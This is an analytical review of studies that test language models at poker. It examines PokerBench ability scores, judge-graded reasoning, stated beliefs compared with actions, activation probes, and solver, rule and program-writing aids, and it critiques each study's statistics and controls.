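Sattiraju, a student at Stanford, gave PokerBench to seven newer models and asked whether a single number describes their ability. GPT-5 mini had the highest action accuracy, 59.9%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 59.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5 mini when the bet size also had to be right. These action accuracies aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's 65.5%, because GPT-4's prompt included five worked examples and the newer models' prompts included none.

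The analysis uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its standard form, the probability that a model gets a situation right is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

where θ is the model's ability, β is the difficulty of the situation, and α is how sharply the situation separates strong models from weak ones. With α = 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time. If poker involves several separate skills, a formula with several abilities per model should predict withheld answers better.

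When Sattiraju let the program find these abilities, a single ability predicted best, though seven models may be too few to reveal more. He then sorted the situations into classes in advance and gave each model a separate ability for each class. The table converts the results into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each version gave to what the model did, right or wrong.

| Abilities per model | Typical probability of the actual result |
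|---|---|
| One | 41% |
| Two, for before and after the flop | 45% |
| Four, one for each correct action | 55% |
| Eight, one for each skill, such as bluffing or drawing | 56% |
| Eleven, for combinations of action and skill | 58% |

Sattiraju concludes that a single score hides meaningful differences. The comparison overstates the case, because the one-ability formula did worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss. Using each model's overall accuracy would give about 51%. The formula probably did so badly because it had to estimate each situation's difficulty from at most seven answers. The last three versions still clearly beat 51%.

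The ability estimates may capture habit as much as skill. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest ability of any model for situations where calling is correct, and the lowest for every other action, because it called almost indiscriminately. Its overall accuracy was 27%, and a player who always called would have scored 25%. Such habits don't explain everything, however, because the predictions got worse in all 20 trials when Sattiraju shuffled the skill labels among situations with the same correct action and the same phase of the hand.

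### Grading the reasons

A wrong answer on PokerBench doesn't show how the model reached it. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore also examined the reasoning that models write before they act. Eight models played Leduc and limit hold'em against three programs trained by reinforcement learning and one based on regret minimization (CFR+ in Leduc, Deep CFR in limit hold'em). Each pairing played 50 hands, then replayed them with seats swapped.

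All eight models lost to CFR+ and to Deep CFR. In limit hold'em, every model lost chips on average over its four opponents, from 42 per 100 hands for o4-mini to 206 for Qwen2.5-3B. In Leduc, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o and o4-mini beat two of the three reinforcement-learning programs, but all eight models lost to the third. With a standard deviation of 5 bb per hand and a big blind of two chips, the total result over 100 independent hands of limit hold'em has a standard error of 100 chips, or somewhat less with replayed deals. The weakest models' losses are therefore convincing, but the differences among the better models are too small to rank them reliably.

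From the written reasoning, the researchers identified three flaws:

- Rough heuristics. Models judge a hand by its general appearance instead of working out the odds or the opponent's range.
- Factual errors. Qwen2.5-3B called a ten of hearts and a two of clubs a "suited connector", although the cards are neither of the same suit nor close in rank. This resembles the misread cards in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*.
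- Actions that depart from the stated reasoning, which the researchers call a "knowing–doing gap". GPT-4o, holding a king and a ten, concluded that the optimal decision was to call, and then folded.

The researchers' main example of the third flaw is weaker. They say Qwen2.5-3B reasoned that it should fold and then raised, but in the transcript they print of a similar hand, its reasoning supports a raise and it raises.

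To measure the flaws, Dai and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini grade 20 pieces of reasoning from each of five models, from 0 to 2 on each point. For the factual grade, the judge also received the correct winning probabilities and ranges. The table shows the grades in Leduc and the chips each model lost to CFR+ in 100 hands.

| Model | Chips lost to CFR+ | Principled reasoning | Correct facts | Action fits reasoning |
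|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 114 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.5 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25 | 1.03 | 1.23 | 1.78 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 24 | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.87 |
| o4-mini | 8 | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.85 |

By these grades, the knowing–doing gap is the smallest of the three problems for every model. On this problem, o4-mini loses three of a possible 40 points. The smallest model's main problem is factual errors.

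There is little evidence that the judge grades correctly. The researchers tuned its instructions on a few examples they had graded themselves. They tested it on 20 pieces of professional-style reasoning written with GPT-5, and all 20 received full marks. This shows that the judge gives high marks to the style its instructions describe, but not that it reliably detects bad reasoning. A second judge agreed closely with the first, but only on the output of ToolPoker, the team's own solver-assisted player, which got nearly full marks from both.

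### Comparing actions with stated beliefs

Even a perfect judge couldn't tell whether the written reasons produced the action, because a model that chose first and justified its choice afterward would get full marks for consistency. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, replaced the judge with calculations. At every decision, they asked a model for its action. In a separate query that didn't show that action, they asked for the probability of each hidden state, such as each card the opponent might hold.

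The models tested were Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters. The five games were Kuhn poker, Leduc, a four-card bidding game called Goofspiel, liar's dice with one die each, and Dark Hex on a 2×2 board, in which players can't see each other's moves. Each model played against four opponents: one that always bets, one trained by self-play, one that follows a CFR+ strategy, and one designed to play a best response. With 10,000 hands per pairing, the models made about 1.2 million decisions.

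The researchers compared each stated belief with the equilibrium posterior, which is what Bayes' rule gives if the opponent plays the CFR+ strategy. They measured the difference by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σₓ |p(x) − q(x)|

The total variation distance between two beliefs is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they share no possibilities. Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker holds the queen and faces a bet. At an equilibrium in which the first player bluffs, the bet comes from a jack with probability 1/4 and from a king with probability 3/4. A model that considers both equally likely has an error of ½(|1/2 − 1/4| + |1/2 − 3/4|) = 0.25, because it puts a quarter of the probability on the wrong card.

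The example also shows how to check an action against a stated belief. A model that says both cards are equally likely should call, because calling is then worth 0 on average and folding is worth −1. If it folds, its action contradicts its stated belief. With the correct belief, both actions are worth −1, so either would be consistent.

The table gives the results without memory of earlier hands. The researchers left out cases that couldn't support a belief score, including most of those in Goofspiel and Dark Hex.

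| Measure | Qwen | OLMo | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of stated beliefs | 0.250 | 0.283 | 0.288 |
| Error if every possibility is equally likely | 0.353 | 0.349 | 0.342 |
| Error if the first belief in a hand never changes | 0.175 | 0.180 | 0.167 |
| Error of stated beliefs after the first decision | 0.420 | 0.423 | 0.428 |
| Error of the unchanged belief after the first decision | 0.491 | 0.419 | 0.417 |
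| Actions that fit the stated belief | 0.528 | 0.390 | 0.431 |
| Random actions that would fit it | 0.376 | 0.361 | 0.375 |

The models' beliefs were more accurate than treating all possibilities as equally likely, but less accurate than computing the right belief once per hand and never changing it. The models learned little from their opponents' actions. After the first decision, when those actions have revealed something, only Qwen did better than the unchanged belief.

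On average, the models' actions fitted their beliefs only a little more often than random choices would have, but the results differed greatly between games. In liar's dice, 44% of Qwen's actions fitted its belief, compared with 14% by chance, while OLMo's 9% was below its chance level of 13%. Many of the poor choices reduced the expected payoff only slightly. In Kuhn poker, 80% of actions were within 0.01 payoff units of the best action, as were 87% in Leduc, assuming CFR+ play afterwards.

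In some cases, a model's action didn't depend on its cards. Each case is one combination of model, game and opponent. Kingston and colleagues could test for this in 38 cases where the CFR+ strategy's most likely action varied. In 10 of those, the model always took the same action when it had the same options in the same seat. OLMo did this against all four opponents in Kuhn poker, and Mistral did it against all four in Leduc.

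This finding depends heavily on the settings. The models ran at temperature 0, so they always gave their most likely reply. At temperature 0.2, which adds a little randomness, OLMo's constant play in Kuhn poker disappeared. Across all testable cases, including those where CFR+ itself didn't vary, the number with constant play fell from 16 to 5. Randomness alone can break a constant pattern, so the fall doesn't prove that the models were basing their play on their cards. With an earlier version of the prompt, Mistral played Kuhn poker without regard to its card, and OLMo mostly didn't. The results on beliefs hardly changed with temperature.

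### Why this doesn't reveal what a model believes

Kingston and colleagues make no claim about the models' internal beliefs. A model's action might follow a belief that it didn't state. The prompt about beliefs also described an opponent who can't be exploited, while the prompt about actions didn't describe the opponent, so a model could have answered both sensibly for different imagined opponents. The researchers checked whether the actions fitted the equilibrium posterior better than the stated beliefs, which might suggest a more accurate hidden belief, but the two fitted about equally well.

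Scoring against the reference can also penalize a correct belief. Against the opponent who always bets, a bet gives no information about the card, so the belief of 1/2 for each card in the Kuhn example is correct, but the test would still give it an error of 0.25. When the models could read a summary and transcript of recent hands, their measured errors rose, from 0.25 to 0.30 for Qwen. The scores can't show whether the longer prompts confused the models or helped them learn how their opponents played.

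None of the three small models is a reasoning model, and each was tested with only one prompt format. They are also far smaller than the leading models in the matches against GTO Wizard AI, so their failures are weak evidence of how those models handle hidden cards.

### Looking for hidden cards inside the network

Researchers can also look for beliefs in a model's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing a prompt. They train a probe, usually a very simple predictor, to recover a hidden fact from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new games, the activations contain information about that fact, but the model may not use that information.

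An early poker study, *Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025), trained a small GPT-2-type model on two million simulated hands. A two-layer probe identified the kind of hand a player held, such as a pair or two pair, about 98% of the time. But the kind of hand can be determined from cards in the record, and the best results came from the model's first layers, so the probe may have computed part of the answer itself. Predictions of the probability of winning correlated at only 0.59 with the simulated values, accounting for about a third of their variation. The study did not try to recover an opponent's exact cards.

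*IRumAI* (2026) probed an Indian rummy program trained by reinforcement learning, not a language model. The probe picked the 13 cards the opponent was most likely to hold and found 47% of the actual hand, about six cards. Counting the cards already accounted for found 37%. The difference suggests that the network also encoded information from the cards the opponent drew and discarded.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for language models. The researchers probed Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B just before each model chose an action. One of their games was a larger version of Kuhn poker with three players, 20 cards and up to three betting rounds. The probes recovered an opponent's card more accurately than the models did when asked directly. Low scores for stated beliefs, like those in *Instrumenting Failure*,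 may therefore underestimate the information a model has.

The comparison favours the probe, however. It was trained on many games labelled with the opponents' real cards, so it could learn how these particular opponents bet. The model had to answer without such training. Sobotka and colleagues use "belief" to mean only the most accurate information that a linear probe can extract, not belief in the philosophical sense.

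They also tested whether this information affects the model's actions. They shifted the activations in the direction the probe associates with a higher opposing card, then compared the resulting actions with those the model chose when the opponent really held such a card. For gpt-oss, the shift brought the actions closer to those choices only about half the time, no better than chance. The model may not use the information, or it may use a more complex form of it that a shift in one direction doesn't reproduce.

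The clearest measure of wasted information comes from simpler repeated games with two actions and no cards, where the hidden fact is how often the opponent chooses each action. In about 95% of these games, a best response to the belief the probe recovered would have earned more than the model did. This was partly because the models preferred the letter A and often failed to choose the better action when it was labelled B. Stronger models did better. For GPT-5.4 mini, whose activations are not public, the gap between beliefs and actions mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

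## Improving a language-model player, and what the score then measures

With default prompting, a language model has to read the cards, recall the strategy and do the arithmetic by itself. Researchers have tried to improve its play by training it on good examples, giving it access to a solver, supplying expert rules, or having it write a program that plays in its place. Each method can raise the score but also changes what the score measures, because part of the skill now comes from the examples, solver, rules or program.

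### Training on expert and solver play

Maugin and Cazenave (2025), in *SpinGPT*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to play Spin & Go. This is a short online tournament in which three players start with 25 big blinds each. The training had two stages:

1. Imitate a professional. Maugin had played the format for a living and supplied 320,000 decisions from those games. The model learned to predict each decision from a one-line description of the hand.
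2. Move towards a solver. The researchers generated 270,000 hands with a solver called InstaGTO and trained the model to prefer the solver's highest-value action to the alternatives. They mixed in 50,000 of the human examples so that the model wouldn't forget them.

Each stage took about ten hours on one graphics processor. After the first stage, the model picked the professional's exact action and amount in 80% of test decisions. After the second, it matched the solver's action to within half a big blind in 78%.

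These percentages have the same weakness as PokerBench scores, because only one action counts as correct, and here that affects the training too. When an equilibrium player mixes two actions, both actions have the same value, so tiny solver errors determine which one becomes the target. The model then learns to take that action every time.

Maugin and Cazenave also had the first-stage model play Slumbot with stacks of 200 big blinds. It lost heavily at first because it kept going all-in, which is often right with 25 big blinds but disastrous with 200. They added a rule that replaced every all-in with a bet of two thirds of the pot or a raise to three times the opponent's bet. With this rule, the model won 13.4 ± 12.9 bb/100 over 30,000 hands.

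The ± is a 95% interval, so the true win rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 26.3 bb/100. The model probably beats Slumbot, but the match doesn't show that it wins by more than ReBeL's 4.5 bb/100. The paper's comparison table also lists PokerGPT, an earlier trained language model, at 15.8 ± 4.9 after 10,000 hands. If PokerGPT's results varied as much from hand to hand as SpinGPT's, its 95% margin would be about ±22.

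The final model never played Slumbot, so the win over Slumbot reflects one professional's decisions, a model that generalized from them, and a hand-written rule about all-ins. The final model beat the first-stage model by 13.2 ± 7.2 bb/100 over 10,000 hands with stacks of 25 big blinds, so the solver stage probably helped in the format it was meant for.

Shorter matches against Slumbot are too short to compare models reliably. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), seven models played 100 hands each. The small model Qwen3-4B won 1.5 big blinds per hand, while GPT-5 lost 0.7. If their results varied from hand to hand as much as SpinGPT's, the gap of 2.2 big blinds has a standard error of 1.6, so it doesn't show that the small model plays better.

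*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, the study that graded models' written reasoning, also reports similar training on Qwen2.5-7B. The model first learned to imitate about 5,000 decisions, for which a CFR+ solver supplied the action and a language model wrote professional-style reasons. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for actions with high regret totals in the solver, meaning actions the solver would have gained by taking more often. In Leduc poker, the trained model's loss to CFR+ fell from 68.5 chips per 100 hands to 34.

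The model's written reasoning changed more than its play. It had learned the style of a professional's reasoning without much of the calculation behind it. On the judge's scale from 0 to 2, the grade for principled reasoning rose from 0.95 to 1.93, but that for correct facts rose only from 0.86 to 1.06.

The researchers argue that the imitation stage is necessary because a version without it lost 64.5 chips to GPT-4.1-mini. But their table lists that loss for a version trained with imitation and then self-play, and a gain of 2.5 chips for the version without imitation, so either the table or the argument must be wrong.

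### Calling a solver

The same researchers concluded that the model needed help with the calculations, and built ToolPoker. At each decision, the model works through four steps:

1. Write some initial reasoning.
2. Send the situation to a poker solver in a fixed format.
3. Receive the solver's action, together with figures such as the chance of winning and the opponent's likely hands.
4. Finish the reasoning with these figures and choose an action.

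A single solver request returns everything, because errors can spread from one request to the next when a model makes several. To teach the procedure, the researchers inserted solver requests and replies into their 5,000 examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for matching the solver's action, following the format and making requests that worked.

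The table shows the chips won against each opponent over 100 hands of limit hold'em. The first three opponents are programs trained by reinforcement learning.

| Opponent | Qwen2.5-7B alone | ToolPoker |
|---|---|---|
| NFSP | −53.5 | +60.5 |
| DQN | −188.0 | +63.0 |
| DMC | −144.0 | +61.5 |
| Deep CFR | −101.0 | −5.0 |

Each result has a standard error of up to 100 chips, so none of the three wins is significant. The overall improvement is more convincing, because the total across the four opponents rose by 666.5 chips, about 2.4 standard errors. The researchers blame occasional mistakes in calling the solver for the small loss to Deep CFR, but 5 chips is well within the noise and needs no explanation.

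The results table has no row for the solver playing these opponents by itself. A model that copies the solver's action every time plays the same way as the solver. If the solver alone would have won 60 chips from NFSP, the model added nothing to the play, and any difference between them would come from failed requests.

The model does have to learn to use the solver, since versions that skipped either training stage played worse in Leduc poker. ToolPoker's score is therefore evidence that a small model can learn to do this reliably. The solver also gives the model the winning probabilities, and the judge that grades its reasoning compares its text with the correct values. The near-perfect grades therefore show that the model reported and explained the figures properly, but not that it could have worked them out.

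### How PokerSkill supplies written expertise

PokerSkill guides the model with rules written by experienced players among the researchers, without changing the model or its access to a solver. The researchers theorize that language models already know concepts such as pot odds and bluffing ratios but often apply the wrong one to the situation. They call this the "decision-binding problem".

At each decision, the system does the following:

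1. The context engine, which is ordinary code, reads the cards, the stacks and the betting. It assigns the hand to one of 23 classes, describes the public cards, and matches the betting to one of about 60 patterns.
2. The engine selects passages from a library with five layers. These cover the rules of the game, starting hands for 12 pre-flop situations, general principles for later rounds, advice for the particular hand and betting pattern, and bluffing on the river. The model sees only the passages that apply.
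3. A budget system works out how much more betting the hand can support.
4. From the budget, the position and the stacks, the code makes a short list of acceptable actions.
5. The model picks an action and an amount, and the code checks that they are legal. If they aren't, which happens in fewer than 0.1% of hands, the code takes the most cautious action on the list.

The budget is a running account of pressure. Each hand class starts with an attack budget for the player's own bets and a defence budget for calling the opponent's. After some bets, what remains is

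B_remaining = B(h, c) − Σₜ w(aₜ)

where B(h, c) depends on the hand class h and the context c, and w(aₜ) is the weight of each earlier bet, which rises with its size relative to the pot. A pair made with the highest public card, with an ace beside it, typically has an attack budget of 3 in a pot with one pre-flop raise. A bet of two thirds of the pot costs 0.85, so the hand can make that bet on the flop, turn and river and still have 0.45 left. Three bets of nearly twice the pot would cost 4.8, which is more than the hand can afford.

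### One hand, from the range table to a bluff

*PokerSkill* includes a full record of a hand in which GPT-5.5 was in the big blind with the five and four of clubs. The dealer raised to 2.75 bb. The engine retrieved the starting-hand table for this situation, and GPT-5.5 re-raised to 9 bb, giving "GTO range table" as its only reason. The dealer called.

GPT-5.3 almost never made this kind of re-raise with default prompting. Here the range table supplied the bluff.

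The flop was seven, six, jack, so any three or eight would complete a straight. The engine classified the hand as a strong draw and gave it an attack budget of 5. It listed one acceptable action, a bet of 25% of the pot. GPT-5.5 bet 5 bb into 18, slightly more than suggested, and the dealer called.

The turn was another six. The bet had used only 0.45 of the budget, and the engine still returned "BET or CHECK-RAISE". But the list of acceptable actions now contained only a check, so GPT-5.5 checked, and so did the dealer.

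A nine on the river left GPT-5.5 with nothing. The three options on the list this time were a large bluff, a small bet and a check. GPT-5.5 bet 21 bb into a pot of 28, reasoning that checking would almost always lose and that the dealer was less likely to have a strong hand after checking the turn. The bluff makes a profit if the dealer folds more than 21/49, or 43%, of the time.

After the flop, GPT-5.5 therefore had a choice of action only once. The rules determined the rest of the plan, apart from small differences in bet size. One hand can't show how often this happens, and the paper doesn't report how many decisions had more than one acceptable action.

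The rules also contain a mistake that applies to this bluff. The river guidance sets the share of bluffs in a player's betting range at bet / (pot + bet), or 43% here. That formula actually gives how often the opponent must fold for a bluff to break even. The correct share of bluffs is bet / (pot + 2 × bet), or 30%. Another line in the same prompt gives the correct ratio for a pot-sized bet, so the model received two incompatible instructions.

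### What the rules score without a model

The researchers tested PokerSkill against GTO Wizard AI in April and May 2026, with at least 5,000 hands per player and AIVAT to correct for luck. They also tested the rules without a language model by having the code always take the first action on the list. The table gives scores and gains in mbb/hand, with one standard error.

| Model | Default prompting | With PokerSkill | Gain over default prompting | Gain over the rules alone |
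|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 | 75 ± 33 | 75 ± 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 | 124 ± 53 | 52 ± 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 | 83 ± 70 | 45 ± 67 |
| None (rules alone) | – | −132 ± 19 | – | – |

The improvements for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are each about 2.3 standard errors, so they are probably real. The improvement for Claude Opus 4.7 could easily be luck. The comparison is cleaner for GPT-5.5 because the same researchers ran both tests. The default score for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, which used a different prompt.

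*PokerSkill* describes every ± as a 95% interval in an appendix, but as one standard error in the caption of its main results. The caption is more plausible, because if ±21 were a 95% interval, GPT-5.5's standard error would be about 1.1 bb/100, smaller than that of any player in the March tests, including the one that always folded. Another appendix, on the history of poker programs, lists PokerSkill's score as −61 ± 66, which matches none of the three results and may come from an earlier run.

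The rules alone scored the same as GPT-5.5 alone, the best model with default prompting, and cost nothing to run. This makes it hard to accept the paper's summary that rules by themselves are not a strong strategy. The paper calls its language-model players competitive partly because they lost less than Slumbot, which lost 194 ± 41. The rules are also competitive by that standard, although their lead of 62 over Slumbot is only 1.4 standard errors.

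Only GPT-5.5 clearly adds anything to the rules, and even that comparison favors the model, because the rules-only player always takes the first listed action, which is a crude way to play. In the hand above, the first action on the river list was the large bluff, so the rules alone would have made the same kind of play as GPT-5.5 at every decision after the flop. But they would bluff every time that list came up, whereas a good player would sometimes check. A fairer control would choose from the list at random or use a very cheap language model.

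The scores also show that the rules and the model largely overlap. A player who folded every hand lost 646 mbb/hand to the same opponent. GPT-5.5 alone avoids 514 of that loss, the rules alone also avoid 514, and the two together avoid 589. Adding either one to the other therefore gains only 75 mbb/hand, because each already provides most of what the other contributes. With Claude Opus 4.6, adding the rules to the model gains 124 mbb/hand, while adding the model to the rules gains 52.

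These results can't confirm the decision-binding theory, because PokerSkill changes several things at once. It tells the model what hand it holds, gives it starting-hand tables, removes bad actions and enforces a plan across betting rounds. Correct card reading or better pre-flop play could account for much of the gain. The PokerSkill paper acknowledges that it doesn't separate the effect of the expert system from that of the model's judgment. Adding the parts one at a time would separate them. For example, one test could tell the model only what hand it holds.

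### The comparison with Slumbot, and "solver-free"

With the rules, GPT-5.5 lost 137 mbb/hand less than Slumbot did, a difference of about three standard errors. But Slumbot played its match in 2022, and no published source shows that it faced the same version of GTO Wizard AI as the language models did. If GTO Wizard AI became stronger in between, the comparison understates PokerSkill's lead. A new match between Slumbot and the current version would settle this, and it would be cheap because Slumbot needs no paid language model.

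The researchers call PokerSkill "solver-free" because it consults no solver during play. But the people who wrote its rules had studied solver strategies for years, and the pre-flop tables give frequencies based on their knowledge of equilibrium play. This is like a professional studying with a solver and then playing from memory. PokerSkill's performance therefore doesn't show that language models can reach this level without the results of equilibrium computation. Similarly, "training-free" means that nobody trained the model on poker for this purpose, though people spent years learning what went into the rules.

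All the tests used one opponent, which the researchers chose because it provides AIVAT. They argue that the rules are general because three different models played better with them. That shows the rules work with different models, but not that they work against different opponents. The published tables could also help an opponent who studies them. For instance, if the code always makes a player check certain draws on the turn, an opponent who sees a bet there can rule those draws out.

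An exploitability test would need far fewer model queries here than for a bare model. When the player uses only the rules, ordinary code can compute its action with every possible hand. With a language model attached, the tester would have to query the model only where the rules leave it a choice.

The researchers expect PokerSkill to improve as language models do. So far there is little evidence either way. Claude Opus 4.7 did no better with the rules than Claude Opus 4.6. The November 2026 ratings by Plomecka and colleagues come from matches between language models. GPT-6 Astra leads at heads-up no-limit with 439 points and GPT-5.5 is third with 412, but their 95% intervals overlap. On the usual Elo scale, a 27-point lead corresponds to an expected score of only 54%.

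### Writing a program instead of playing

A language model can also write a program that plays poker for it. In Husky Hold'em Bench, Kumar and colleagues gave each model five stages to write and refine a program, then had the finished programs play a round robin at six-player tables. Claude 4 Sonnet's programs came first. The leading models' programs mostly played in a balanced or aggressive style, while the lower-ranked models' programs played more defensively.

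*CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which models write competing programs for several games, has since used the same game engine for poker.

This approach removes the main obstacle to measuring a language model's play, because a finished program can play a million hands without another query to the model. With the standard deviation of 8.8 bb per hand seen at six-player tables, the standard error would fall to 0.9 bb/100. The program can also output its action probabilities for any hand, so a researcher could use AIVAT or local best response.

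But playing a million hands measures only one program, and the same model might write a much better or worse one on its next attempt, so researchers need many programs from each model to compare them. Kumar and colleagues averaged over several trials for this reason. The ranking also depends on the other programs at the table, as it does in contests between language models.

A good result shows that a model can turn knowledge of poker into working code, but not how well the model would play by itself. A model that has learned how counterfactual regret minimization works could write a solver and still misread its own cards when playing.

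Some evidence from outside poker suggests that language models in 2025 had difficulty writing strategic programs. In *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* (2025), programs by students and by language models competed in about 40,000 matches of a market game that involved bidding and planning. Students' programs consistently took the top five places, and very simple programs beat 33 of the 40 written by models. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so this result is a poor guide to what they could write now.

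### Does using a tool count as the model's own skill?

ToolPoker argues for counting solver use as part of a model's ability. It describes tool use as a natural strength of language models and encourages researchers to look beyond improving what a model can do unaided. On this view, asking a model to compute an equilibrium without a solver is like testing an accountant without a calculator. People who rely on a system care whether its decisions are good, and a system that knows when to consult a solver, queries it correctly and understands the answer has a useful skill. Human professionals also learned much of their strategy from solvers.

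*GTO Wizard Benchmark* reflects the opposing view by testing models without tools. If models could use a good enough solver, all those able to copy its answers would score about the same, and the test would no longer distinguish models that understand hidden information from those that don't. The score also wouldn't indicate how well a model would handle a negotiation or another problem for which no solver exists. Online poker sites generally have a similar rule for people, who may study with a solver but may not consult one during a hand.

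The two sides disagree mostly about what the test is for. A buyer choosing a system should count the tools' contribution, while a researcher studying how a model reasons should not. Both need to know how the tool or the rules score without the model. PokerSkill reports that score, so readers can tell that GPT-5.5 added something to the rules. ToolPoker does not report it, so its wins can't be divided between the model and the solver.

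A model that writes its own solver fits neither view neatly, because the tool is the model's own work. The fair comparison is with a model given a finished solver, since the difference in their scores shows what the first model could build for itself.

| Set-up | Given to the player | What the model supplies | Claim that a good score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompting | The state of the hand and the legal actions | Card reading, strategy and arithmetic | The model finds good actions unaided |
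| SpinGPT | A professional's decisions and solver answers in training; against Slumbot, only the former and a rule about all-ins | Generalization from the examples to new hands | Training on these examples produces a good player |
| ToolPoker | A solver's action and figures at every decision | Correct requests, and actions that follow the answers | The model can operate a solver reliably |
| PokerSkill | Hand labels, starting-hand tables, budgets and a short list of actions | A choice from the list and a bet size | The model and the rules play well together; the model's share is the gain over the rules alone |
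| Husky Hold'em Bench | A game engine and five stages of work on the program | The strategy and the code | The model can write a program that beats those of other models |
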